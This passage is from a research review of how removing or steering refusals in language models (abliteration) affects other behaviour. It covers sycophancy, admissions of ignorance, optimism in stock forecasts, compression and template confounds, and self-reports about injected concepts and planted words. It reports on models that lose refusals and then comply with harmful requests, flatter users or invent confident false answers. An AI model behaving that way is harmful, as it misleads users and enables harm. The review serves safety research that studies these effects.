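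Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap between signal and behaviour in ten models. They subtracted the model's score for the likeliest opening of an admission, such as "I don't know", from its score for the likeliest opening of an answer, so a result of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. This difference was generally lower for unanswerable questions, which shows that the scores partly reflect whether a question can be answered. But it was still zero or higher for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11 per cent in one Qwen model to 41 per cent in one Gemma model. The parts of the model that favour answering act early, and the parts that favour abstaining act later and often fail to outweigh them. A small shift towards answering could therefore make the model answer questions that had scored just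 below zero, even if it lost no knowledge.

### Evidence that the two refusals share machinery

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that "I don't know" and "I won't" overlap inside a model. The researchers built 213 sets of four questions. In each set, one question asks about something fictional or unsupported, another asks for something the model should withhold, and each of these is paired with an answerable question in nearly the same wording. In six models, the shifts in activity that accompanied the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike.

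A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also sorted the knowledge questions correctly 81 to 86 per cent of the time, but a probe trained on the knowledge questions was correct only 58 to 63 per cent of the time on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that refusal is determined first and the reason for it in the model's last layers. If they are right, deleting the safety direction removes much of what the two behaviours share.

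Son and colleagues' figure is so much higher than Aaliyan's or Du and Hu's that the choice of questions probably affects the result. They kept only sets in which all six models refused both kinds of question, which selects for cases where "I don't know" takes the form of a clear refusal. Their knowledge questions also come from sensitive areas, such as finding someone's phone number, and may trigger safety caution even when the person does not exist. They tested the directions by adding them, which made models refuse more, and did not test whether deleting the safety direction stops a model from admitting ignorance.

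*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used knowledge questions on everyday topics, such as who wrote a novel that does not exist. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the directions for missing knowledge and for safety was only 0.19. Even so, shifting the model's activations against the safety direction made it less likely to answer that it didn't know. When asked who plays a made-up character in the film *When We First Met*, the model originally answered that it did not recall such a character, but after the shift it named an actress who does not exist.

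This looks very similar to the invented composer case, but the intervention pushed the model's activity along a direction, whereas abliteration deletes the direction. Deletion sets the activity along it to zero, while a push can drive it well past zero to the opposite side, so pushing may affect abstention in cases where deleting would not. Aaliyan and Joad and colleagues did delete the direction, and many or all of the admissions survived in their tests. Their results are more relevant to abliterated models.

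Kazei suppressed admissions of ignorance in Qwen3-1.7B by pushing against a direction for "I don't know" on 30 questions that the model had declined. At the strongest setting, 77 per cent of the responses were wrong answers and 17 per cent were still refusals, so hardly any were right. The model still correctly answered 93 per cent of the 30 questions it had originally got right. Suppressing the admissions mostly produced confident errors and did not uncover hidden knowledge. Kazei did not test whether the "I don't know" direction coincides with the one for safety refusals.

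### Making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making Llama-3-8B more truthful made it refuse less. They identified a direction in the model associated with false answers on TruthfulQA and pushed the model away from it. At the strongest setting, accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions rose from 14.4 to 26.1 per cent, and the success rate of harmful requests from one test set rose from 0.8 to 74.8 per cent. A milder push raised accuracy to 20.2 per cent and the success rate to 27.9 per cent. If refusing and telling the truth were both parts of a single tendency towards caution, the more truthful model should have refused more.

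The researchers traced this to attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some of the heads that contributed most to false answers also contributed to refusals, so damping them reduced both. Abliteration also removes refusals, but it tends to lower truthfulness. Both results fit the idea that refusal and truthfulness share some components, so an edit aimed at one can raise or lower the other. They are harder to explain with a single scale that runs from cautious and truthful to compliant and false.

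## Sycophancy when refusal is suppressed

Suppressing a chat model's refusals can also make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users, flatter them or validate their choices at the expense of accuracy or judgement. The main evidence comes from *SteeringSafety* (2025), in which Siu, Crispino and colleagues changed one behaviour at a time in three small models and measured many other behaviours. They used steering, which temporarily changes a model's internal activity while it writes an answer, whereas abliteration permanently edits the weights.

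### Kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy includes several behaviours that need not change together. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) lists seven situations in which pleasing a user conflicts with giving an independent answer. The user may make a false claim, reason badly, propose a bad plan, defend questionable conduct, express a biased judgement, look for emotional support or make a harmful request. In the emotional cases, a good answer acknowledges the user's distress without accepting unsupported accusations. A model that confirms a user's delusions also accepts unsupported claims, but with more serious consequences.

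Counting compliance with harmful requests as sycophancy would spoil a study of refusal removal, because any model that stops refusing would become more sycophantic by definition.

A model can also agree with a user without being sycophantic. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, put both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B in separate conversations. The model agreed 90 per cent of the time with a user who thought books were better than films, but it disagreed about as often with a user who preferred films, so it had a stable preference for books. On seven other topics, such as cats versus dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took 93 per cent of the time on average. Yet it almost never agreed with clear falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. A model that is very sycophantic about matters of taste can evidently show little sycophancy about well-known facts.

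When Buchan then steered the model towards disagreement, its agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89 per cent. Its agreement with well-established truths started at a similar level but fell by only 14 per cent. If a test presents only one side of an issue, a change in the model's opinions may look like sycophancy.

### How SteeringSafety measured side effects

Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to suppress refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, one goal at a time, and tried five steering methods for each goal. They then compared the steered model with the unsteered one on tests of everything they had not tried to change.

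The sycophancy test uses 110 prompts from DarkBench, a benchmark of manipulative chatbot behaviour. GPT-4o judges the answers and marks one as sycophantic if it is even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's existing views. An example is an answer that encourages climate scepticism because the user mentions reading about it in a conservative newspaper. Another 110 prompts test for "user retention", which means building a false sense of friendship, for instance by answering as if the chatbot were human. Siu and colleagues group these tests under "social behaviours", along with tests of whether a model favours its own developer's products and whether it describes itself as a person.

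The sycophancy prompts mainly test agreement with a user's slanted views, while the retention prompts are closer to flattery. The study did not separately test whether models validate feelings or delusions, or praise bad plans, so its results cannot confirm Samuel Hunter's observation that some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to dangerous plans.

### What happened when refusals were suppressed

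Siu and colleagues summarise side effects in a figure they call entanglement. For a group of n tests, it is

entanglement = √[Σ (score after − score before)² / n]

Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out and gives large changes more weight. If one score changes by 20 points and three others don't change, the entanglement is 10 points, whereas the plain average is 5. The researchers also calculated how much of the squared total came from scores that got worse. The table shows both figures for the runs in which they suppressed refusals, combining all three models and five methods.

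| What the tests cover | Entanglement (points) | Share from changes for the worse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 99 |
| Commonsense morality | 9.7 | 92 |
| Truthfulness and faithful rephrasing | 6.6 | 30 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72 |
| Explicit and implicit bias | 2.8 | 88 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93 |

The social behaviours changed most, and almost entirely for the worse. Siu and colleagues highlight significant harm in sycophancy and user retention. The 12.9-point change covers all four social behaviours, so sycophancy alone may have changed by more or less.

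The figure probably understates the effect on a model that actually stops refusing. In trial runs, two of the five methods made the models comply with 54 to 80 per cent of harmful requests, while compliance never exceeded 7 per cent with the other three. If those three weak methods did not change social behaviours, the entanglement for the two strong ones would be about 20 points.

Reducing hallucination changed the social behaviours by only 4.2 points, and reducing bias changed them by 3.7. But those interventions also had much less effect on their own targets, so the smaller changes don't prove a special link between refusal and sycophancy.

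The scoring leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. GPT-4o's agreement with human judges on DarkBench averages 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends, not precise measurements. They also limited answers to 64 tokens, about 50 words. Models often open with agreement and raise objections later, so the limit may have cut off some objections. It applied to both steered and unsteered models, but it would still exaggerate the change if steering only moved objections later in the answer.

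Part of the increase could also come from sycophantic answers that refusals had been hiding. A model passes the sycophancy test whether it declines to discuss a slanted claim or honestly corrects it. User retention raises a similar problem. When a user asks for friendship, a chat model may reply that it is an AI and cannot be a friend, which is honest but also a way of declining. Joad and colleagues found that safety refusals are not fully separate from other kinds, so suppressing safety refusals may also suppress these replies. Losing them would not necessarily mean that the model had become more ingratiating in general.

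Surprisingly, 70 per cent of the squared change in the truthfulness row was improvement. The row combines a two-choice version of TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model distorts an opinion when asked to rephrase it. If the gains came from the rephrasing test, they would fit the court experiment, in which an abliterated Llama model softened its summaries less, and would be compatible with the usual losses on TruthfulQA. The combined figure does not show which test produced the gains.

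### Bias and morality

Siu and colleagues conclude that suppressing a model's refusals of harmful requests does not uniformly make it more toxic or immoral. They tested explicit bias by asking models whether they agreed with hateful statements from the ToxiGen dataset, and morality with 750 ethical dilemmas that had a correct answer. Suppressing refusals made the results on both tests much worse in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed them in Qwen2.5-7B.

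Kabir and Tiganj found the opposite pattern on ToxiGen when they abliterated the same two models, with a much larger loss in Qwen than in Llama. The vulnerability therefore does not appear to be fixed in either model and may depend on the exact intervention or the wording of the test. Neither study's results can safely be assumed to hold for other modified copies of Llama or Qwen.

Suppressing refusals made Qwen's social behaviour worse, but not its answers about morality and hateful statements. This also makes it less likely that sycophancy is part of a general decline in character.

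### Which effects survive milder steering

The figures above come from fairly mild steering. Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed next-word probabilities on harmless instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, yet sycophancy and user retention got worse. As with the Qwen model that asserted more falsehoods after abliteration, a small average change on ordinary prompts did not rule out a larger change in a particular disposition.

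When the researchers dropped this limit, steering suppressed more refusals but often more than doubled the side effects. They then tried conditional steering, which switches on only when a prompt resembles the harmful requests. This suppressed refusals as well as steering without the limit did, but it still had side effects, close to those of steering with it.

An abliterated model has no such switch, because the edit applies to every prompt, including a request for feedback on a poem. The milder and unlimited settings are therefore better guides to abliteration than the conditional one.

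The social behaviours were also the most sensitive to suppressing refusals in smaller models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

### From steering to edited weights

Steering lasts only while someone applies it, whereas an abliterated model is downloaded with the change already made. But one of the two effective methods in *SteeringSafety* removes the refusal direction throughout the model as it runs, so an abliterated copy should behave in much the same way. The sycophancy result is therefore relevant to abliterated models, but the pooled figures also include methods that work differently, so they are not an estimate for any particular abliterated model.

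The result is less informative about compliance training, because the tone of the training examples could by itself change how sycophantic the model becomes. Eager or flattering examples could make it more sycophantic, and blunt ones could make it less so.

### How common side effects are

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours in two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each behaviour at five strengths, collected answers to 96 prompts, and had a judge model score every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. For each pair of steered and measured behaviours, they calculated how much the measured score rose or fell as the steering got stronger. Between 47 and 52 behaviours per model responded reliably enough to their own steering to be included as steered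 behaviours.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. A link between refusal and sycophancy is therefore not remarkable in itself. But an arbitrary disturbance probably wouldn't produce one, because steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

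In the smaller Gemma model, steering the tendency to take initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. About 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which models became more elaborate or more terse. Refusals are often short, so suppressing them might push a model towards fuller, more accommodating answers that a judge could read as ingratiating. However, roughly half of the significant side effects changed little when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data. They also found that safety-related behaviours fit into the overall pattern differently in Gemma and Qwen, which is consistent with the mixed results on bias and morality.

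Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. The size of an effect depended mainly on which behaviour it affected. To predict whether that behaviour would increase or decrease, they used ordinary text to estimate how a change in one layer would carry through to later layers. Their predictions were right in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases they flagged as major, which is accurate enough to help decide what to test.

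Comparing steering directions worked much worse. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects, and directions more similar to the refusal direction did not have more effect on refusals. A small angle between the refusal and sycophancy directions would therefore be weak evidence that changing one behaviour changes the other.

One reason is that steering one behaviour often affects a second differently from how steering the second affects the first, whereas the angle between their directions is the same in both cases. Where both effects were significant, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. So even if suppressing refusals increases sycophancy,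 reducing sycophancy may not increase refusals.

### Whether less sycophancy means more refusal

Wang and colleagues tested this with three Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs they added an internal signal associated with sycophancy during training. This technique comes from research on persona vectors, which are directions inside a model that correspond to character traits. Because the signal was already present, training did less to make the model produce it. When the researchers removed the signal after training, the model was less sycophantic than one trained on the same answers without it. Training with the opposite signal made the model more sycophantic, at least at modest strengths.

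The method gave them models with different levels of sycophancy, which they measured on 400 prompts. They then tested whether the models refused harmful requests. In the largest model, sycophancy fell by 62.0 per cent compared with ordinary training, but refusals rose by only 2.1 per cent. In the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, refusals fell. Adding random signals could raise refusals as much as adding the sycophancy signal, so even the small gain may have been unrelated to sycophancy. Making the models more sycophantic did not consistently reduce their refusals either.

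These were pretrained base models, which have had little training to refuse, so a chat model might respond differently. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied much the same technique to three chat models and also found no consistent effect on compliance with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on sycophantic answers had pushed the sycophancy score to at least 89 per cent, and the strongest steering cut it to 28 per cent. Compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while compliance with another fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with the first set did not change, and compliance with the second rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

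Using the technique against a different trait can strongly affect refusals. When Tang and colleagues used it against hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance on the first set fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, although the hallucination score was still 77 per cent. But training on hallucinated answers appears to have weakened the model's refusals in the first place, and the steering may mostly have prevented that damage.

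### Whether sycophancy and harmful compliance are one trait

In the *SteeringSafety* experiments, making a model less eager to please mostly did not make it refuse more. This counts against the simplest explanation for the paper's result, which is that eagerness to please leads a model both to agree with mistaken users and to answer harmful requests. If one trait caused both, suppressing refusals would strengthen it and so increase sycophancy, but weakening it should also increase refusals.

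The results fit better if refusing requests and resisting a user's views rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, while sycophancy also has separate causes. Removing the shared mechanisms would weaken both refusal and resistance, but reducing sycophancy through one of its other causes would leave refusals mostly unchanged. This is still a guess, because none of these researchers traced the shared mechanisms inside a model.

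The results could also differ because the experiments used different models, methods and measures of sycophancy. Siu and colleagues steered finished chat models and measured the reinforcement of slanted views and false friendship. Wang and colleagues trained base models on new answers and measured excessive flattery and validation. A fair test would use the same model and the same sycophancy prompts in both directions.

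Sycophancy seems to affect refusals more when a user pushes for an answer than when a harmful request comes without pressure. Wang and colleagues repeated the harmful requests with a fixed sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers greatly weakened refusals under this pressure, and adding the sycophancy signal during training prevented some of the loss. In the largest model, the best version recovered about 95 per cent of what was lost, and its gain in refusals under pressure was 4.9 times its gain on direct requests. The researchers selected these versions from several they had trained, so the figures may overstate the benefit.

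## Optimism and confidence in 21,600 stock forecasts

Refusals complicate the sycophancy results, because a model that declines to discuss a slanted claim passes the test. Fafuła's stock-forecasting experiment avoids this problem because no model refused to forecast. Two original models and their abliterated versions read the same evidence and predicted whether the share price of each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Each abliterated model predicted more rises than its original.

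### Why stock forecasts can reveal a disposition

The original models were Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and the same developer had abliterated both. For every company and week, Fafuła gave all four models the same instructions, analysts' briefs and debate transcripts, so that only the model making the decision changed. An automated system had produced the briefs and debates beforehand. Each model made every forecast five times because its answers vary between attempts. For 60 companies over 18 weeks, that came to 5,400 decisions per model, or 21,600 in total.

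Whether a share will rise or fall in a given week is close to a coin flip, so interpreting the evidence better hardly improves a model's forecasts. If one version of a model consistently predicts "up" more often than another, the most likely reason is therefore a difference in optimism. On a task with clear right answers, the two versions could also differ because one interprets the evidence better.

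None of the four models did better than an investor who bought the shares and held them. The abliterated Gemma gained 0.57 per cent a week when the market rose and lost 0.61 per cent when it fell, while the original stayed within 0.05 per cent of zero in both cases. The gains came from optimism rather than skill, since betting on more rises makes money when the market rises and loses it when the market falls.

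Random mistakes would also change the forecasts, but they would move the share of "up" answers towards half. If 40 per cent of an original model's answers were "up", replacing them all with coin tosses would raise that share by only 10 percentage points. A damaged model might still answer "up" by default. Fafuła's ability checks make this unlikely for Qwen, whose two versions scored the same. They are weaker evidence against it for Gemma, whose answers became less specific after the edit.

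### The rise in optimism

Fafuła preregistered a prediction about optimism, and it held in both model families. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of "up" forecasts after abliteration, with the interval for the overall result in brackets.

| Weeks | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Market rose | +13.8 | +5.9 |
| Market fell | +9.0 | +10.3 |

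In a typical week, the abliterated Gemma predicted stock gains for about seven more of the 60 companies than the original Gemma did, and the abliterated Qwen predicted gains for about four more than the original Qwen.

Shares tend to move together when news affects the whole market, so 60 forecasts provide less evidence than 60 independent ones would. To account for this in the intervals, Fafuła repeatedly drew sets of whole weeks at random, with repeats allowed, and measured how much the difference varied between sets. Gemma's margin of error is nearly 4 points either way, compared with about 2 if every decision were treated as independent, but the result is still far from zero.

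A rising market cannot explain the gap. Both versions of each model were given information about the same market, so good news could make both more optimistic, but there is no obvious reason it would affect the abliterated one more. The gap also appeared when the market fell, and in Qwen it was larger then. In each family the abliterated model was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks, and in the other two weeks the difference was at most 2.3 points.

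Unmodified models already tend to be optimistic about shares. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, gave five models tools for researching large American companies. The models, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, predicted gains in 69 to 76 per cent of cases, but only 51 per cent of the shares rose. These cases were easier than Fafuła's, because Guo and colleagues kept only cases where the available evidence supported what later happened. A researcher who tested only abliterated models could easily mistake this optimism for an effect of the edit.

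Fafuła notes that the shift could be part of a general increase in positivity or agreeableness, and suggests testing the models on subjects other than finance. The abliterated models may also be more easily swayed by the briefs and debates they are given. If these leaned towards good news, a more suggestible model would predict rises more often without being more optimistic. Deliberately gloomy briefs would help to separate the two explanations, because a more optimistic model should still predict rises more often than its original, while a more suggestible one should predict them less often.

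### Confidence moved in opposite directions

The models also rated their confidence in each forecast. After abliteration, this rating rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by only 0.008 in Gemma. The intervals for the two families do not overlap, so the two edits had different effects on confidence.

Fafuła takes this as evidence that abliteration does not simply disinhibit a model. Disinhibition would mean that safety training makes a model cautious in general, and that removing refusals lets it say what it would otherwise have said. That could explain why both abliterated models were more optimistic, but both should then have become more confident too, and Gemma did not. The argument would be stronger if Gemma's confidence had fallen further. The result mainly rules out a version of disinhibition in which every kind of caution weakens in every model.

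In both families, the abliterated models also justified their decisions at greater length and used fewer words of uncertainty when required to criticise their own forecasts. Fafuła labels both findings exploratory, meaning that they did not test a prediction made in advance. Comparing many measures will produce some differences by chance, so these two need confirmation on new data. The count of uncertainty words also relied on a fixed list, so it would miss doubt expressed in other terms.

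The models' behaviour did not change to match their language. A model that is nearly undecided should often change its answer when given the same choice again, so Fafuła used the five repeats to check for this. The abliterated models' decisions were no less stable than the originals', even for Gemma, whose stated confidence was slightly lower.

Other research has found a similar gap between what models report and what they choose. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards taking risks, then gave them questionnaires and two gambling games. Steering directions built from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but never changed how the models played. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed how they played in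 all 16 comparisons but had only weak effects on the questionnaire answers. Kocielnik and colleagues counted a change only if it was clearly larger than the changes random directions produced.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, conclude that a model's stated confidence is not interchangeable with confidence calculated from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B in 20 random directions, the effects were small and mainly on stated confidence. Fafuła's result is about stated confidence, so any disturbance of the model may have caused part of the change.

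### False results from compression and templates

The main result of Fafuła's pilot study did not hold up without compression. In the pilot, the abliterated model expressed less doubt than its original and no longer gave the lowest confidence ratings, which Fafuła called an "excision of doubt", but the two models had been compressed with different software. Without compression, Gemma's stated confidence changed in the opposite direction, and only the counts of uncertain words changed in the same direction as in the pilot.

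Compression rounds a model's weights to save space, and the rounding errors can change how the model behaves. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured this in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of prompts designed to get round its refusals, compared with 45.0 per cent for the uncompressed model. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was no better at recognising harm.

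Kaya used different software to compress two copies of Qwen2.5-3B to the same average of five bits per weight. When given the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request, one copy continued it 4.1 points more often than the uncompressed model, while the other showed no significant change. A difference between two compressed files, like those in Fafuła's pilot, could therefore come entirely from the compression.

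A general quality check may miss such a change. When Kaya added half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama's weights, it barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary answers, but the model's compliance fell by 5.8 points.

Studies of how compression affects models' confidence have found mixed results. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which 4-bit compression lowered models' confidence in correct answers, especially when they were already unsure. The size of the shift varied between model families. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports little change in average confidence overall, but a 10 per cent drop for a 4-bit Mistral-7B on one test. A researcher who compares only one pair of models therefore cannot assume that the effect on that pair is small.

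The main experiment had a different problem, the outdated chat template that came with the abliterated Gemma. The template caused no visible error, and Fafuła found the problem only by checking the final text sent to the model, token by token, against the logged counts.

Templates can affect behaviour even when nothing is wrong with them. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight chat models about themselves with and without their templates. Removing the template lowered the share of answers containing a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 53 to 36 per cent, and raised the share claiming feelings or experiences from 1 to 15 per cent. Someone who compared an original model with a modified copy that had lost its template could wrongly attribute such changes to the removal of refusals.

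Official templates also vary, sometimes within one model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a family whose two smaller models format the start of an answer differently from the two larger ones. The researchers used each model's own template before and after training, so the difference could not affect their main comparison. They verified every prompt before testing.

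Any before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same template for both versions and a check of the text each one receives. Both versions should preferably be uncompressed. Using the same compression software on both is better than mixing two kinds, but compression can still affect them differently, because the rounding errors depend on the weights and the edit has changed some of them. Eight-bit copies are a safer compromise, since none that Kaya tested showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests.

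### The missing control edit

Fafuła compared each original with a single abliterated copy and did not edit either model along a random direction. The intervals for optimism show how much the result varies from week to week, but not how much it would vary from one edit to another.

That second kind of variation can be large. Kaya made six random changes to Llama-3.2-3B's weights, each as large as the 4-bit rounding error, and the model's compliance changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with an average of −1.1. Qwen's 7.4-point rise in optimism is about the size of the largest of these changes. Gemma's 12.2-point rise would be harder to attribute to such variation. The comparison is loose, because Kaya altered much smaller models in a different way and measured a different behaviour. The agreement between the two families adds only limited support, since two random edits, each equally likely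 to raise or lower optimism, would both raise it one time in four.

A random disturbance can also affect one model much more than another. When Maczan steered three models in random directions, Qwen's disclaimer rate fell by 25 percentage points, while Llama's and Gemma's hardly changed. Maczan could not explain the difference.

The lack of repeated edits also weakens Fafuła's explanation for the reversal in confidence. Fafuła argues that the cause must lie in the original models, because the same developer abliterated both. But Kaya's random changes pushed a single model in both directions, so two edits can have opposite effects even without a difference between models. It is also hard to confirm that the two edits were equivalent, because the developer has not fully published the procedure. Several separate edits of each model would show whether Gemma and Qwen consistently respond differently.

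The experiment covered one task in one language, Polish, and the models played a single role. The extra optimism might be specific to that role and not appear in ordinary conversation. The market also rose in most of the 18 weeks, although the results from falling weeks make this less of a concern. Fafuła released all 21,600 decisions and the analysis code, so other researchers can check the statistics, but they cannot rerun the forecasts with another developer's edit or a random control because the briefs and debates come from an unreleased private system.

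## What models report about their own internal states

After abliteration, the stock-forecasting models stated different levels of confidence, but Fafuła had no record of their internal states to check those statements against. Researchers can check a self-report by altering a model's internal activity or its words and then asking the model about the change. Removing refusals made a model's reports much more accurate in one such test, but made several models' reports less accurate in another.

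### Noticing an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced the first test with Anthropic's Claude models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied it to Google's open-weight Gemma3-27B. The researchers found the pattern of activity for a concept such as bread by recording the model's activity when they asked it about bread and subtracting its average activity for 100 unrelated words. They told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. In each trial, they either added a pattern to the model's activity or added nothing, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

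Adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread, so naming the concept is not very informative. Reporting that something is there is harder, because the bread pattern has no obvious connection to that report.

The original Gemma detected 10.8 per cent of the injections and raised no false alarms. After abliteration it detected 63.8 per cent and raised false alarms in 7.3 per cent of the trials without an injection. The share of injections that it both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. But its accuracy at naming the concepts it detected did not improve, going from 43 per cent before abliteration to 38 per cent after.

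The researchers used a weak injection for this comparison because stronger ones made the modified model incoherent. At twice the strength, the original model detected about 38 per cent of injections, still without false alarms. The sixfold increase is therefore partly due to testing at a strength where the original does badly, although the modified model's score also exceeds that 38 per cent.

They repeated the experiment with Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, this time subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. At each model's best setting, abliteration raised this difference by between 14.6 points in OLMo and 58.2 in Gemma. Choosing the best of many settings inflates these figures. The average gain across settings with a weak injection was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo. Each setting also had only ten trials without an injection, so one false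 alarm changed the false-alarm rate by ten points.

### Whether models had learned to deny what they detect

The researchers suggest that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this had suppressed true reports. Such denials are common. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which tested 115 models, describes a consensus among the major developers that models should deny having experiences or preferences. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the standard denial through the published training data of the model OLMo 2. The denial was almost absent from the text used in the first stage of training but common in the example dialogues that taught the model to chat.

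*Mechanisms* tested this explanation by training the five original models, with the refusal direction intact, to prefer answers that affirm inner states over answers that deny them. Detection improved in all five models when the preferred answers claimed something that works like a feeling without being a human one, and in four when they claimed inner states outright. False alarms stayed near zero in both cases. Training on emotional language instead caused a surge of false alarms, and training on tentative language had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the claims about inner states, not on the tone of the answers.

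Chat training must have helped to create the ability to detect injections as well as suppressing its use. Before chat training, Gemma had not learned the standard denials, yet it still could not do the task, answering "yes" in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

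The researchers also found components in Gemma that produce "no" by default and that an injection switches off. These components still worked after abliteration, so abliteration did not simply remove the default "no". It may have let evidence of an injection affect the answer by other routes, but the researchers did not establish how.

### Recognising words the model did not choose

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* tests a different kind of self-report. The researchers planted words in some of a model's answers to harmful requests and let it write others freely. They then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The table shows the percentage of 1,085 requests for which each of six models said it had intended its answer.

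| Model | Own words: original | Planted words: original | Own words: modified | Planted words: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2 | 28.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8 | 40.6 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5 | 27.4 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9 | 42.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5 | 35.4 | 42.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.4 | 86.3 | 62.2 | 59.2 |

Five of the original models claimed planted words as their own less often than words they had written, by 10 to 42 points. Abliteration nearly erased that difference. The original Qwen3-32B showed almost no difference across the full set of requests, but it did show one on the requests where the planted words changed whether its answer was safe.

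Some of the models may have had little self-knowledge to lose when their refusals were removed. When they disowned planted words, Llama models mostly cited their policies and Gemma models a failure of their safety protocols. The researchers also planted harmless text unrelated to the request. The two smaller Qwen models claimed this text as often as their own words, so they had apparently been objecting to harmful content without recognising that someone else had supplied it. After abliteration, a model that no longer objects to such content has no reason to disown it, since it might well have written something similar itself.

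Both Gemma models disowned the harmless text even more often than the harmful text. Llama fell in between. For these three models, the original difference probably includes some recognition that the words were out of place. The researchers ran this check only before abliteration, so it cannot show whether that recognition survived.

The wording of the question also matters. The Qwen models almost always said no when asked if anyone had tampered with their answers, whether or not the researchers had planted words. So even before the edit, they gave no sign of recognising interference.

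Training models to answer the question about intention correctly widened the difference between their answers about their own words and about planted words in all six models with at least 8 billion parameters. It did not strengthen refusals, and most models became more likely to go along with the planted words. If recognising planted words and refusing were a single trait, both should have improved.

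### What random directions reveal

To check whether the change was specific to refusal, the researchers who planted the words repeated their test after deleting random directions, as they had done with general knowledge. They tried ten random directions for each model because the effects vary.

In Gemma-3-27B, deleting the refusal direction cut the difference between the model's own words and planted words from 13.1 points to 2.4. The difference was between 14.7 and 19.9 points after the random edits.

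The result was much less clear in the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random edits cut the difference from 27.6 to 10.9 points on average, and deleting the refusal direction cut it to about zero. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, with the random edits removing much of the difference. In Qwen3-14B, the random edits removed the difference as completely as the refusal edit did. The random edits barely affected general knowledge, so a model can pass an ordinary ability test while its answers about itself change a great deal.

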